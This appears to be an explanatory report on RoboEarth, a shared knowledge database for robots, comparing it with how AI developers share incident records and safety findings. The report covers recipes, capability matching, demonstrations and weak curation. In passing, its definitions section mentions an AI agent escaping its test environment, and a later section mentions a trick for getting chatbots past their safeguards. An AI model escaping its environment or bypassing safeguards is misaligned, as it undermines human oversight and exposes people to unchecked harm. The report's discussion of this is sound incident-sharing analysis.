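# RoboEarth and the sharing of learned behaviour and failure records among AI developers

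## What can be shared, and how the cases are compared

RoboEarth was a European research project of the early 2010s that built an online database through which robots could share what they knew. Its designers wanted to end duplicated work. Waibel, Beetz and colleagues (2011) wrote in *A World Wide Web for Robots* that thousands of robotic systems "solve the same essential problems over and over again", because what one machine works out stays inside it.

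Companies that develop AI systems have a similar problem, which concerns failures at least as much as skills. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm done by AI systems. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of what had gone wrong, and that without one "every product team starts from zero".

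The two complaints have much in common. The robot that Waibel and colleagues imagined would log its failed attempts as well as its successful ones, and AI developers share abilities as well as warnings. Both groups need to make one party's experience usable by another party with a different system, and to give that second party some reason to rely on it.

RoboEarth's designers wrote about robots, and no published work seems to have compared their project with the practices of AI companies, so this report makes that comparison itself. The closest work is *Silicon Language* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which compares RoboEarth with pooled collections of robot data and with Voyager, a program in which a language model writes and stores its own skills for the game Minecraft. *Silicon Language* also objects that research on transferring skills tends to skip the questions of who decides what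 to publish and who validates it, but its proposal is for robots only. The proposal in *RecipeMasterLLM* (Bozcuoğlu and Liu, 2025) is also limited to robots. It describes a language model trained to write the task descriptions that RoboEarth's engineers had mostly written by hand.

### Six kinds of thing to share

The simplest thing to share is a written procedure, or list of steps. Bozcuoğlu and Liu give an example for a robot taking a cup from a table to a sink: approach the table, grasp the cup, move towards the sink, place the cup on it. RoboEarth called such a procedure an action recipe, and the recipe also listed what a robot needed to carry it out. The steps don't specify how to close a gripper or turn a wheel. Each robot supplies its own version of "grasp" and "move", so two robots with different wheels can follow the same recipe.

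A description of an object resembles a wardrobe's data sheet, which lists the height, the width and the side on which the door opens. RoboEarth's object models covered how to recognise an object and how its parts move. For a cupboard door, the description of movement consisted of a radius and an axis of rotation.

Training data consists of examples, and the recipient has to train a system on them. A set might contain ten thousand photographs of cupboards, each labelled "open" or "shut", or recordings of many robots pulling at cupboard doors, with the camera images and arm movements from each attempt. Two recipients can train on the same recordings and end up with systems that behave differently.

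In a policy, somebody has usually done the learning already. A policy is a rule, usually learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A thermostat that has picked up a household's habits has a small one: it takes in the hour and the temperature and switches the heating on or off. RoboEarth's robots exchanged one that fits on a page. Their maze had 48 squares and a robot could make four moves, so a table of 192 scores covered every case. If Q(s, a) is the score for making move a from square s, the policy is

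π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a),

which means that on square s the robot makes the move with the highest score.

Most current policies are neural networks, which use weights instead of a table. Weights are the numbers inside a trained network that determine its behaviour. NTIA's *Glossary*, from the US agency for telecommunications policy, defines them in much the same way. A language model's weights play the same role, mapping the text so far to what comes next. Nobody can read through tens of billions of weights the way a person can check the table's 192 scores against a drawing of the maze.

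The last two kinds concern things that go wrong. McGregor mentions a recognition system that mistook the lettering on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate. Suppose the system then sends a fine to a motorist who was nowhere near. That is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety limit. An incident record would state what happened, when, with which system and to whom. If a clerk spots the mistake before the fine goes out, the event is a near miss, which could have become an incident but caused no harm. Now suppose an engineer tests the camera by walking past it in a printed shirt, and it misreads the letters. The engineer has a safety finding, which is knowledge about a weakness, a dangerous capability or a safeguard, whether or not an incident has occurred. Other developers can use the finding to decide what to test, and the incident record to see what harm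 the fault can cause.

These words have no settled meaning in the field. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They count near misses as incidents and use "issue" or "flaw" for a condition of the system, which is close to what a safety finding describes. In *Name it to tame it*, the intergovernmental OECD uses "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". If an AI agent gets out of its test environment but damages nothing, it has caused an incident under the definition used here, because it broke a safety limit. Wei and Heim would also call this an incident, because harm could have followed, but the OECD would call it a hazard. Comparing counts from two databases is therefore of little use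 until someone has compared their definitions. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would support work on common definitions, according to the House Science Committee's summary of *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

The choice of word can also determine whether a company has a legal duty. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, already exchange safety findings. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this continuing, mutual exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after an event that meets a set threshold. The Forum would leave many near misses below the threshold and handle them through voluntary channels. It argues that very broad duties make serious reports harder to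 spot and make companies wary of sharing early signs. That may well be right, though the duties would fall on the Forum's own members.

### What "machine-readable" adds

A person can read a scanned accident report, but to ordinary software it is little more than a picture. NIST's *Machine-Readable*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, repeats the definition in US law, which requires that a computer can easily process the data "without human intervention while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". Preserving the meaning is the hard part, because a program can easily copy the number 40 from a document and still lose the fact that it is the width of a door in centimetres.

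Named fields fix some of this, since a field called "width" with a stated unit leaves nothing to guess. An ontology goes further. It is a formal vocabulary that defines classes of things and their relations so that software can reason about them. With an ontology, a robot that needs a container can find an entry for a bottle, even if the entry never uses the word "container".

Liu and colleagues give a complete record for a behaviour in which one vehicle follows another through dust. Under "dependencies", the record requires a laser scanner with at least 16 channels and at least ten readings a second. A robot with an eight-channel scanner can reject the record before anyone has looked at it. The record also separates safety rules from safety settings. Each recipient must adopt the rules unchanged, such as the rule that an emergency stop overrides all other commands. It must work out the settings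 again for its own body, and may not make them laxer than the publisher's. Top speed, for example, was 5.56 metres per second for the vehicle that produced the behaviour and 1.0 for the one that received it.

An entry can be in a valid format and still be false. When Bozcuoğlu and Liu asked their model for a recipe to "serve me a drink", the output classed a mug as a drinking bottle and a table as a bed. Because both entries are in a valid format, software will process them as readily as accurate ones.

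Language models have made the distinction less clear, because they accept ordinary prose as input and some of what AI developers now share is written instructions for a model to follow. Prose still has no fields that a program can check before use, and two models may act differently on the same sentence. Bozcuoğlu and Liu had their model write in RoboEarth's formal vocabulary because robot control software cannot act on a paragraph of English.

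### The five questions

Five questions apply to every case. What is stored? How can a user tell whether it will work for them? Who adds it, and who checks it? Who may use it, and for what? What can be withdrawn?

This list resembles one by Wei and Heim, who describe incident reporting systems along seven dimensions, including who submits and receives reports, whether the law requires them, who may know the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. None of the seven covers whether a record fits the recipient's own system or how to withdraw a wrong one. That is reasonable for their purpose, because an authority does not install the incident reports it receives, whereas a robot that downloads a recipe does something very like installing it.

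What developers store determines much else about sharing, including how they correct mistakes. Anyone who finds a mistake in a written procedure can delete the faulty line, but a mistake in a neural network can rarely be traced to a single weight, and the usual remedy is more training.

A user can judge whether an item will work by comparing requirements or by trying it. RoboEarth compared a recipe's listed requirements with a robot's description of itself, a step known as capability matching. This is quick but catches only the problems that somebody thought to list. Liu and colleagues add a trial, in which the receiving robot tests the behaviour in simulation, then to a limited extent in the real world, and labels it usable, partially usable or unusable. A behaviour that fails on safety is unusable however efficient it is. Trials take time, and a recipient who cannot run many of them will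 rely on the publisher's evidence. For the dust-following behaviour, that evidence consists of five runs, one of which the operator marked as failed. The record includes an explicit note that nobody measured how well the vehicle kept a safe distance, which is probably the figure a recipient would want first.

The reader of an incident record wants to know whether their own system has the same fault. They cannot tell from a record that describes the harm but omits the cause.

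The third question is about curation, which means deciding what enters a shared collection, checking it, and correcting or removing it. Checking can mean confirming that the file opens, verifying the contributor's identity, or watching the procedure run on a second machine, and these take very different amounts of work. Curation continues after the rules are in place. McGregor reports that after eight years, the AI Incident Database still constantly refines its criteria for what to include.

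The fourth question has two parts because access and purpose need separate answers. A description of a trick that makes a chatbot drop its safeguards helps the engineer who will fix the flaw, but it also helps anyone who wants to use the trick before then. Competitors also worry that material shared to make models safer may make a rival's model better. A collection can limit who gets in, what members may do with the contents, or both, but limits on use are much harder to police.

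### Delisting, revocation and recall

As an example of the fifth question, a robot might upload instructions for opening a kitchen cabinet that give the door's radius, the distance from hinge to handle, as 60 centimetres when it is really 40. A robot that downloads the instructions may have no way of noticing the error. Waibel and colleagues describe a test in which a precise robot arm learned how a cupboard door swings. A second robot with poorer sensors then pulled the door along a path computed from the stored radius and axis, without correcting the path as it went. Given the wrong radius, a robot using this method would strain the hinge or lose its grip.

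By the time anyone finds the error in the instructions, twelve other robots have copies of them. One owner has built the instructions into a longer routine for putting away dishes. Another has recorded a robot's attempts to follow them and used the recordings to train a general policy for opening cabinets.

Delisting an item removes it from the catalogue, but downloaded copies remain in use. If twelve robots downloaded instructions for pulling open a door before the delisting, they will keep using those instructions, although a thirteenth robot will not find them in the catalogue.

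Revocation notifies everyone who holds the item that they should no longer rely on it. Either the people who run the database must know who the twelve owners are, or the robots must check back before each use. A robot without a connection will miss the notice either way. The owners still decide whether to stop using the item, and the one with the dish routine has to remember that it includes the cabinet instructions.

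Recall removes the item from use everywhere, including copies and things built from it. All twelve copies must be removed, and the dish routine needs a new step. The policy is harder to correct because the effects of the wrong radius are spread through its weights, so nobody can simply delete a line. The owner can train the policy again without the bad recordings, or return to an earlier version. Liu and colleagues designed their system to restore the earlier version automatically when a newly adopted behaviour fails, which works only if the robot has kept that version. Removing the recordings from the owner's files would not help, since a trained policy runs without them.

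## RoboEarth: how one robot's knowledge reached another

Universities in Eindhoven, Munich, Stuttgart, Zaragoza and Zurich built RoboEarth with the electronics company Philips, and the European Union contributed about four million euros. In *Understanding the RoboEarth Cloud*, Gajamohan (2013) divides the system into a language, a store, and computing power that robots could use over the internet. Gajamohan's slides explain action recipes with a scene from the film *The Matrix*, in which a woman who cannot fly a helicopter phones for a pilot program and is able to fly one moments later.

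The comparison overstates what RoboEarth could do. A RoboEarth recipe for flying a helicopter would have listed steps such as starting the engine, taking off and steering for the roof, but she would already have needed to know how to do each one.

### Three layers and a shared vocabulary

Waibel and colleagues arranged the system in three layers. The top layer was a server that held the database. The bottom layer contained each robot's skills, such as MoveTo, Grasp and Detect, which its engineers had programmed for its motors and sensors. The middle layer consisted of generic components, software that ran on each robot but did not depend on its hardware, and that mainly interpreted recipes. Because the bottom layer controlled how each robot moved, robots with different wheels could follow the same recipe.

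The middle layer also had to handle stored information going out of date. Each robot kept a model of its surroundings and updated it from its own sensors tens of times a second. The server kept a second model, which drew on data stored by other robots and could adjust the robot's model at most about once a second. If a bottle disappeared from view for two seconds, the software treated it as still on the cupboard, but if the robot came back the next day, the software gave a much lower probability to the bottle being there. A downloaded position was therefore only a good place to start looking.

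The database held object models, maps and action recipes. Some maps were grids of free and blocked space, which a robot could navigate by but could not query. Others listed recognised objects, each with its position and the time a robot had last seen it. Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues describe in *Representation and Exchange of Knowledge About Actions, Objects, and Environments* how a robot found the right map. Every map had an address, from the city down to the room, so a robot could search for all the rooms on the third floor of Karlstrasse 45 in Munich, or for any kitchen in that street.

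All these entries drew their terms from one ontology. Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues report in *The RoboEarth language* that it had about 130 classes of action and several thousand classes of object. Each class inherits the properties of the broader classes above it. The action PuttingSomethingSomewhere is a kind of transport, so it has a starting place, a destination and an object. It consists of picking the object up, carrying it and putting it down, and two further statements fix the order. Classes inherit requirements in the same way. The ontology records once that every kind of reaching needs an arm that can move, so any recipe with a reaching step inherits that requirement even if its author forgot to mention it.

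### Serving a drink, step by step

The project tried out most of its ideas on one task, bringing a drink to a patient in bed. *Exchange information via RoboEarth*, a tutorial for the reasoning software KnowRob, goes through the task command by command for two robots, a two-armed research robot called the PR2 and a care robot from Eindhoven called Amigo.

The PR2 first queries the database for a recipe labelled "serve a drink". It could also have searched by description, for example for any serving recipe in which the robot handles a bottle. The recipe has five steps: drive to the bottle, grasp it, drive to the bed, hold the bottle out, and open the gripper. Grasping has its own recipe of six smaller steps, including reaching for the bottle, closing the gripper and lifting. The main recipe also lists the recognition models the robot will need, which are for the bottle, the bed and the cabinet.

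Along with the query, the robot sends a description of itself that covers its joints, its sensors and its software. Put in plain words, the central rule of capability matching is that a component is missing if the task, or any step inside the task, requires it and the robot does not have it. A task is feasible if nothing is missing. If R(t) stands for everything that task t requires, including whatever its steps require and whatever it inherits, and H(r) for everything that robot r has, then t is feasible for r when

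R(t) ⊆ H(r),

which means that every item in the first set is also in the second.

The two sets need not use the same words. Tenorth and colleagues give the example of a robot that wants to fetch water. The recipe requires an "environment map", which the robot lacks, and a search for that exact name would find nothing in the database. The database does have a map for ordinary laser scanners and another for scanners that tilt. The ontology classes both as environment maps and the robot's Hokuyo sensor as an ordinary laser scanner, so the software downloads the first map.

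A match is still weak evidence that the task will work. Tenorth and colleagues write that the procedure "cannot guarantee successful task execution"; it can only establish that something is definitely missing. A robot whose gripper slips on wet plastic would still pass a check for a gripper. In *RoboEarth Semantic Mapping*, a later paper from the project, Riazuelo, Tenorth and colleagues acknowledge that robots often have an ability only to some degree, which is hard to record because each ability would need its own measure. They recorded different kinds of navigation, but not how good a robot was at any of them. In the recent system by Bozcuoğlu and Liu, the robot's control software repeats the check before each action and aborts at the first mismatch. This catches abilities that are missing later in the task, but doesn't detect whether the robot is poor at the abilities it has.

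When Tenorth and colleagues ran the drink task, the robots had every capability they needed but lacked the recognition models for the bottle and the bed, which they then downloaded. The PR2's self-description lists 158 components. Finding the recipe and matching it against that list took about 1.41 seconds, and the download took another one to two seconds. This is a small delay for a robot about to drive across a room. Tenorth and colleagues give no timings for a database with hundreds of competing recipes, and they had not yet settled how a robot should choose between them.

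Capability matching only accepts or rejects an item, but the RoboEarth server could also alter a map to fit the robot that needed it. Many robots work out where they are with a laser that sweeps a single flat plane, which for Amigo lies about 30 centimetres above the floor. A flat map drawn at a different height may show different obstacles. In *Server-sided Automatic Map Transformation in RoboEarth*, Perzylo, Schießle and colleagues had the server keep a three-dimensional map of the room. The server read the height of the laser from the robot's self-description and cut a slice of the map at that height. For route planning, it made a second map that flattened everything between the bottom and the top of the robot into one layer. This map showed the full top of a table even if the laser could detect only the legs, so the robot would not drive into the edge.

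Next, software on the robot turns the recipe into a program. In the project's reference version, the program consisted of goals such as having the bottle in the right hand, and a planning system worked out coordinates for phrases like "in reach of the patient". The recipe doesn't mention that the bottle is inside a closed cabinet, so the PR2 finds this out by querying the map it has just downloaded. If the software could not solve a problem, the robot was supposed to ask a person. Riazuelo and colleagues later stored small pieces of code in the database for translating each kind of step. When two of them suited the robot equally well, a human operator chose between them.

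The stored model of the closed cabinet has no information about its hinges, so the PR2 estimates the joint while it pulls the door open and records the joint's type, position and radius. The PR2 has opened only one door in one room, but the software rewrites the result before uploading it so that it describes every cabinet of that model, a square Ikea shelf unit with doors. The new entry gives the hinge's position relative to the body of the cabinet. When Amigo recognises the same model in a different building, it can calculate where the hinge must be. This generalisation is safe enough for factory-made furniture but would be risky for the doors of an old farmhouse.

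### Two kinds of robot in one maze

The project's first demonstration used a maze of 48 squares, which Waibel and colleagues marked out on a floor six metres by eight. They used football-playing robots from Stuttgart and Eindhoven. The Stuttgart robots had four wheels and the Eindhoven robots three, and their software was too different for either type to use the other's knowledge directly. Engineers gave both types the same five skills: moving one metre forward, back, left or right, and detecting whether a neighbouring square was blocked.

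The robots took turns going through the maze, always from the same starting square to the same target. The first one moved at random. At every step it noted which neighbouring squares were blocked and recorded a small penalty for the move. When it reached the target, it updated the whole table of scores, called a Q-matrix, and uploaded it. The next robot downloaded the table, used it to choose its moves, and uploaded an improved version when it arrived. After several rounds the scores settled, and all the robots took the shortest path.

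### An invented example: three cells in a corridor

A much smaller case shows where such scores come from. The numbers here are made up. Take a corridor with cells A, B and C from left to right, in which a robot starts in A and has to reach C. It can move left or right. Every move costs 1 point, and arriving in C earns 10. The standard rule for updating a score is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

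where r is what the move earned or cost, s′ is the cell it led to, α sets how fast the robot learns and γ how much it cares about later rewards. Waibel and colleagues do not give the values they used. With both set to 1, the rule becomes simple: the score of a move is its own reward plus the best score available in the next cell.

All scores start at 0. The first robot wanders right to B, left to A, right to B again and right to C, then works backwards through its trip to score each move. Moving right from B earned 10 points and lost 1, so it scores 9. Moving right from A lost 1 point and led to B, where the best score is 9, so it scores 8. Moving left from B lost 1 point and led to A, where the best score is now 8, so it scores 7. The robot never tried moving left from A, so that score is still 0.

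| Cell | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (never tried) | 8 |
| B | 7 | 9 |

A second robot downloads this table of four numbers, which is a learned policy, and does no learning itself. In A it compares 0 with 8 and moves right, and in B it compares 7 with 9 and moves right. It has no map of the corridor and no program for finding routes, but it arrives in two moves, where the first robot needed four.

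Now suppose the second robot's engineers had defined "right" the other way round. The file downloads without an error, and every number in it is correct. In A, the robot looks up the best move, goes "right" and hits the wall. Each bump lowers the score by 1, so the robot hits the wall eight or nine times before it tries "left". Eventually it learns to go "left" and reaches C. It then uploads a table that suits its own definition, and the first robot downloads this table and drives into the wall.

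Tenorth and colleagues write that a robot that finds nothing useful in RoboEarth is in the same situation as it would be without the system. But a robot that finds an entry and interprets it differently than its author intended can end up worse off, and if that robot then uploads an entry of its own, the other robots using RoboEarth can end up worse off too.

People had prevented all of this in the real maze. Both types of robot could move sideways without turning, both tracked their position on the same floor, and the engineers had defined each move as one metre in an agreed direction. A move also counted the same in the scores for every robot. If one type had been very slow at moving sideways, it might have followed the table along the shortest path when a longer one was quicker.

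Waibel and colleagues present the maze as an illustration that sharing can speed up learning, but they do not report how many runs it took or how long a robot would have needed on its own. The robots took turns and each continued from the latest table, so one robot making the same number of trips would probably have learned about as much. Sharing reduced the number of trips each robot had to make, since a newcomer could skip the exploration altogether. That saving is modest with two robots but would be large with a thousand.

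### The hospital room and the cabinet door

In January 2011 the team had Amigo serve a drink in a mock-up hospital room in Eindhoven. The robot began with skills for moving, perceiving and mapping, but no information about the room, the objects or the task. It downloaded that information after receiving the written command ServeADrink. According to Waibel and colleagues, the robot used the bottle's last known position to decide where to search first. Because it had the bed's dimensions, it needed to see only one side to work out how much floor the bed covered. They conclude that such prior knowledge can greatly increase speed, but here too they give no times, with or without the database.

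The *Project Overview* from TUM, the Munich partner, describes the recipe in this trial as "pre-shared", meaning that Amigo did not get it from a robot that had worked out how to serve drinks. The trial is good evidence that a robot could find, check and use what was in the database, but weaker evidence that one robot had taught another.

In the first cabinet door experiment, a precise robot arm learned how the door swings. It started from a guess and pulled along the corresponding path. The arm was compliant, meaning it gave way when the door pushed against it. The software measured how far the door had forced the arm off the planned path, corrected the guess, and repeated this until the estimate was good. A second, less precise robot then used the result.

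At a workshop in Munich in February 2012, two complete robots also shared a model of a cabinet door as part of the drink task, in which the bottle was shut inside the cabinet. The PR2 opened the door, learned how it moved and uploaded the improved model. Amigo then repeated the task in a similar room with the same type of cabinet. Its arm was not compliant, and Tenorth and colleagues state that Amigo could not have opened the door without the downloaded model.

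This is the project's best result on its central question. The second robot did something it could not otherwise have done, because it used what the first robot had found out. The evidence is still thin. Tenorth and colleagues infer from the hardware that Amigo would have failed without the model, but they do not describe an attempt without it. They also report no success rate, and both rooms contained the same piece of furniture.

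The hinge was a fortunate thing to share because the radius and axis belong to the cabinet, and any robot can compute its own path from them. A recorded arm movement also depends on the arm that made it and on where the robot was standing. *A Survey of Knowledge Representation in Service Robotics* (2018) describes later work with the same reasoning software in which one robot drew on another's experience of opening a fridge. The second robot had to adjust the first one's movement because the state of the fridge and its surroundings differed.

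### What the project measured

Tenorth and colleagues considered a quantitative evaluation of their system "hardly possible" because figures such as the time taken to serve a drink mostly reflect the robot's hardware, not the language in which the recipe is written. They asked instead whether the language could express everything important, whether the software could draw the inferences it needed, and how much the robots could do without help.

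The argument is sound for execution times, but other results could have been counted. The most useful count would have been how often a robot passed the capability check and then failed at the task, since that would show how well the check predicts success. The papers on the drink task don't report it, though with so few robots and one main task, the figure might not have meant much.

Riazuelo and colleagues did put numbers on parts of a later version. They had a robot search for a bottle in a room where it already knew the positions of the large furniture. The system estimated likely hiding places from a database of common-sense statements, each of which pairs an object with a location. The probability of finding object O at location L was

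P(O | L) = (entries that pair O with L) / (all entries for L),

and Bayes' rule then gave the most likely location for a given object. The software also worked out where the robot would have to stand to see each of those places. In a simulated hospital room, this came to 9 positions at most, against 40 for a search that covered the entire room. In a suite of two rooms it was 15 against 100.

The reduction is large, but it depends on the bottle being on a bed, a cabinet or a shelf. The guided search may miss a bottle on the floor in a corner, which the exhaustive search will find. The figures also count positions, from which the researchers infer a shorter search. Only part of the advantage comes from robots sharing knowledge, because although the map of the furniture could come from another robot, the idea that bottles tend to be in cabinets came from the common-sense database.

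In another test, they loaded a robot with the object models relevant to a hospital room, then added irrelevant ones, up to a total of 500. As the number of models grew, recognition took longer and the robot found fewer objects, so a robot that had copied the whole database would have been worse at its job. The test illustrated a warning Waibel and colleagues had given in 2011 that more information does not automatically improve a robot's performance.

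### The dropped drink and the limits of a recipe

The project ended with a demonstration of four robots in Eindhoven, which NL Times' *Researchers to demonstrate internet for robots* (2014) announced for 16 January 2014. New Atlas' *RoboEarth "Wikipedia for robots" demonstrated* describes what each robot did. Two robots of different models followed the same instructions to explore and map two hospital rooms. A patient asked a third robot for a drink, and it looked up how to do this in RoboEarth. The fourth, which had no knowledge of the room, used the first two robots' maps to deliver the drink. In CBS News' *Researchers demonstrate "Wikipedia of robots"*, the researcher Heico Sandee says the benefit is that the robot going to the patient does not have to learn the surroundings again.

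Cursor's *Cooperating researchers make robots learn from each other*, an account from the university in Eindhoven, reports that the drink ended up on the floor and that there were some minor glitches, but still calls the test "an absolute success". The mishap may have happened at a rehearsal, because the photograph of Amigo approaching a milk carton in Inquirer Technology's *Europe launches RoboEarth* (2014) dates from the day before the official event. Sjoerd van den Dries, a doctoral candidate on the project, told Cursor that the software was experimental and that the team cared more about what went on inside the robot. That is a fair defence, because the maps and instructions had reached a robot that had never seen the room, which was what the team had set out to show.

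A patient would see it differently, and the bottle was dropped at a point where the recipe offered little help. In the version Tenorth and colleagues published, the robot moves its hand above the bed and then opens the gripper, without checking whether the patient has taken hold of the bottle. None of the reports gives the cause of the drop or establishes that the robot was following this version, so the missing check is only a possible explanation.

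Adding a line to the recipe would have solved only part of the problem. A person handing over a bottle loosens their grip as they feel the other person pull harder. RoboEarth's language could not describe this. An object model could help a robot choose where to grasp a bottle and how hard, but recipes could not contain movements, accelerations or forces that change during the action. Tenorth and colleagues acknowledge that each robot had to work these out with its own planning software, and that this could be a serious limitation for tasks that need dexterity.

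A recipe therefore could not give a robot a new basic skill. With the simpler of the project's two programs for executing recipes, the whole drink task required only three skills, which the robot had to have already: navigating, moving the gripper and opening it. Recipes could usefully combine such skills into tasks that nobody had programmed the robot to do. But if a robot had no skill for unscrewing a cap, a recipe containing "unscrew the cap" would fail the capability check, and nothing in the recipe would help the robot learn.

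The same abstraction also helped when Tenorth and colleagues used RoboEarth for robots that recommended products to customers in a convenience store. They found it very important that the behaviour was written as a recipe rather than as compiled program code, because a recipe was easier to change and to put on several robots. People could read a recipe and reorder its steps without knowing anything about the motors.

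Tenorth and colleagues were looking for a compromise in which a recipe would include constraints on movement that each robot's controller could interpret. Later projects mostly trained neural networks on recordings of the movements instead. René van de Molengraft, who led RoboEarth, told Cursor that the system was a prototype and that a product could easily be ten years away.

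## Who checked RoboEarth's contents, and what became of it

RoboEarth was a four-year research project, funded by EU grant 248942, that began in late 2009. *Connecting robots world-wide*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's register of research projects, lists Eindhoven as the coordinator. The partners divided the work by expertise. According to Cursor, Stuttgart designed the database, Zaragoza worked on perception and mapping, and Zurich studied learning and built the cloud computing service. Markus Waibel, who worked on the project, writes in Robohub's *Robot learning in the cloud* (2013) that a number of companies took part through an Industrial Advisory Committee, but he does not name them.

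No partner seems to have been responsible for checking what robots uploaded. This probably mattered little while most entries came from the partners' own laboratories. But people outside the project could also use the database, and the project wanted many more of them to do so.

### Free code and a request to share back

In September 2011 the team released its software for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free platform that many research robots run on. *RoboEarth ROS stack released* (2011) describes tools that let anyone with a Kinect, Microsoft's depth camera, record an object from several angles and upload the model for others.

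RoboEarth's documentation for these packages lists the BSD, GPL and LGPL licences. A BSD licence lets people use and alter the code as long as they keep the copyright notice and disclaimer. The GPL and the less strict LGPL also require anyone who distributes an altered version to provide its source code. None of the three requires anyone to upload the maps or recipes that a robot produces with the software.

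Heico Sandee, the programme manager, told the Associated Press (2014) that the project only asked users to "send what they've done back to the system". Nothing in the code licences made this request binding. A company could have downloaded every hinge model in the database, improved them for its own robots and kept the improvements to itself.

The project doesn't seem to have published a licence for the database's contents. Its researchers liked to compare RoboEarth to Wikipedia, but people who edit Wikipedia agree to a licence each time they save a change, and anyone who republishes an altered article must share it on the same terms. Someone who uploaded a map to RoboEarth would have had no such terms to rely on if a company later sold the map.

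### Who could change an entry

Anyone could read the database without an account. Users needed a key to add, change or delete an entry, and could request one on the project's website. RoboEarth's documentation for the database interface mentions no check on applicants and no difference in rank between users.

According to the source code of the program that robots used to contact the server, Perzylo's *REConnectionHadoop.java* (2010), each recipe, map or object model arrived with an author, a description and a list of time-stamped variants, so the server apparently kept some history. The program took the first variant on the list, and none of the documented commands restored an earlier one. To undo a bad change, a user would have had to find the old text and upload it again. Replacing an attached file, such as an image, was riskier because the program deleted the old file before uploading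 the new one. If the connection failed between the two steps, the entry could be left without its file.

A request to delete an entry consisted of a web address containing the entry's name and the user's key. The program sent this address without encryption, so anyone watching the network traffic could have copied the key.

The documentation doesn't specify whether a key worked only on its owner's entries, but KnowRob's tutorial suggests that it also worked on other people's. Readers create a hinge for a cabinet door, using placeholder numbers, such as a radius of 0.33, instead of a real robot's measurements. The next commands would upload the result to the shared database. They are marked "DO NOT CALL!" because running them would spoil the entry for the next reader, and this warning may have been the entry's only protection. Running them would also have attached the note "updated by PR2"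 to numbers that no PR2 had measured.

Users could also extend the vocabulary, which was useful because nobody can list every object in advance. In the language specification of August 2010, Tenorth and colleagues imagine a robot sharing a recipe for raisin cake when the ontology has only a general class for baked things. The robot defines "cake" and "raisin cake" itself and puts the definitions in the same file as the recipe. Any robot that downloads the recipe also receives the definitions and can apply its existing knowledge of baked things, but a mistaken definition would have spread in the same way.

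RoboEarth had a delete command, but none of the project's published documents seems to contain a policy for using it. They do not specify who could request a deletion or on what grounds, or whether anyone would notify the robots that had already downloaded the entry.

### Ratings and moderators

The 2010 specification included fields for evidence of a recipe's quality, namely the number of times robots had attempted it, the number of successes and a probability of success. Tenorth and colleagues also thought it useful to know who had made a recipe, because one from a very similar robot is more likely to work. They called this "basic support" and planned to extend it once they had learned which information mattered.

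An invented example shows why the type of robot matters. Suppose that PR2 robots have tried a recipe for opening a cabinet 50 times and succeeded 47 times, while Amigo robots have tried it ten times and succeeded once. The overall probability of success is

P = (47 + 1) / (50 + 10) = 0.80.

This figure implies that the recipe would succeed four times in five on an Amigo, but it has failed nine times in ten on similar robots.

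By 2013 the team had not decided how to use such numbers. Tenorth and colleagues asked whether ratings based on robots' experiences could ensure the quality and safety of the database, and whether it would need human moderators. They wrote that the current version did not yet address these questions, but that a large database open to everyone would need answers to many of them. They hoped to adapt methods that had worked for websites written by their users. Robots had an advantage here because they could automatically rate every download and upload a detailed record of what had happened.

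However, automatic ratings depend on a robot detecting its own failures. A robot that counts the drink task as done once its gripper has opened would record a success even if it dropped the drink on the floor. Ratings also can't protect the first robot to try a dangerous recipe, or the people near it.

Human moderators would have caught different mistakes. A careful moderator might have noticed that the drink recipe never checks whether the patient is holding the bottle, but could not have told by reading whether a cabinet door has a radius of 40 or 60 centimetres. To check that, the database would have needed a second measurement of the same kind of cabinet and a rule for resolving disagreements between robots.

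The project had deliberately postponed such matters. In 2011 Waibel and colleagues expected a worldwide network to worsen existing legal, moral, privacy and safety problems and to create new ones, but judged these risks to be "currently dwarfed by the technical challenges". That order of work was reasonable for a few laboratories with mock hospital rooms, but would have been a poor choice for a public service, because rules about ownership and removal are much easier to introduce before strangers have contributed.

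### Copies on other people's servers

Waibel and colleagues wanted other organisations to run their own copies of RoboEarth, making the database a network of many servers, but the project steered users towards the central server. RoboEarth's wiki recommended the central server as a way of joining a community. Perzylo's program also had that server's address written into its code, so anyone with a separate server would have had to edit the code. It is unclear whether any outside organisation did so.

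Independent hosting would let a hospital keep the maps of its wards on its own machines, but it makes mistakes harder to withdraw. If someone in Stuttgart deletes a faulty entry that the hospital has copied, the hospital's robots will still find it on the hospital's server. The documentation describes no message that one server could send to another about a correction, and the people in Stuttgart might not know that the hospital's server exists.

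The 2011 design by Waibel and colleagues included an interface through which a robot could subscribe to changes in the database. In their example, a cleaning robot receives a notice when a patient has left the room, so it does not have to keep checking. A robot could have used the same interface to learn that someone had corrected a recipe it relied on, which would have been a form of revocation. Waibel and colleagues do not propose this use, and the later list of commands includes none for subscribing.

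Recipes built from other recipes complicate the matter further. The drink task includes the recipe for grasping a bottle, so correcting that recipe once would improve every later download of the task, which is a strength of the design. But Waibel and colleagues also describe a server program that could detect two recipes with the same goal and merge them into one with two branches, such as one for a robot with a hand and another for a robot with only a tray. Deleting a faulty original would leave its steps in the merged version.

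### Home maps and liability for a bad download

Open access to RoboEarth's maps and their addresses did no harm while the project used mock hospital rooms. Its researchers were clearly thinking of real homes too, since Tenorth and colleagues note that private homes usually have no room numbers. If people had uploaded maps of their homes under the same rules, a stranger without an account could have asked for any kitchen in a named street and seen when a robot had last detected each object in it. Waibel and colleagues' examples of stored information include how often a robot had found the patient in bed.

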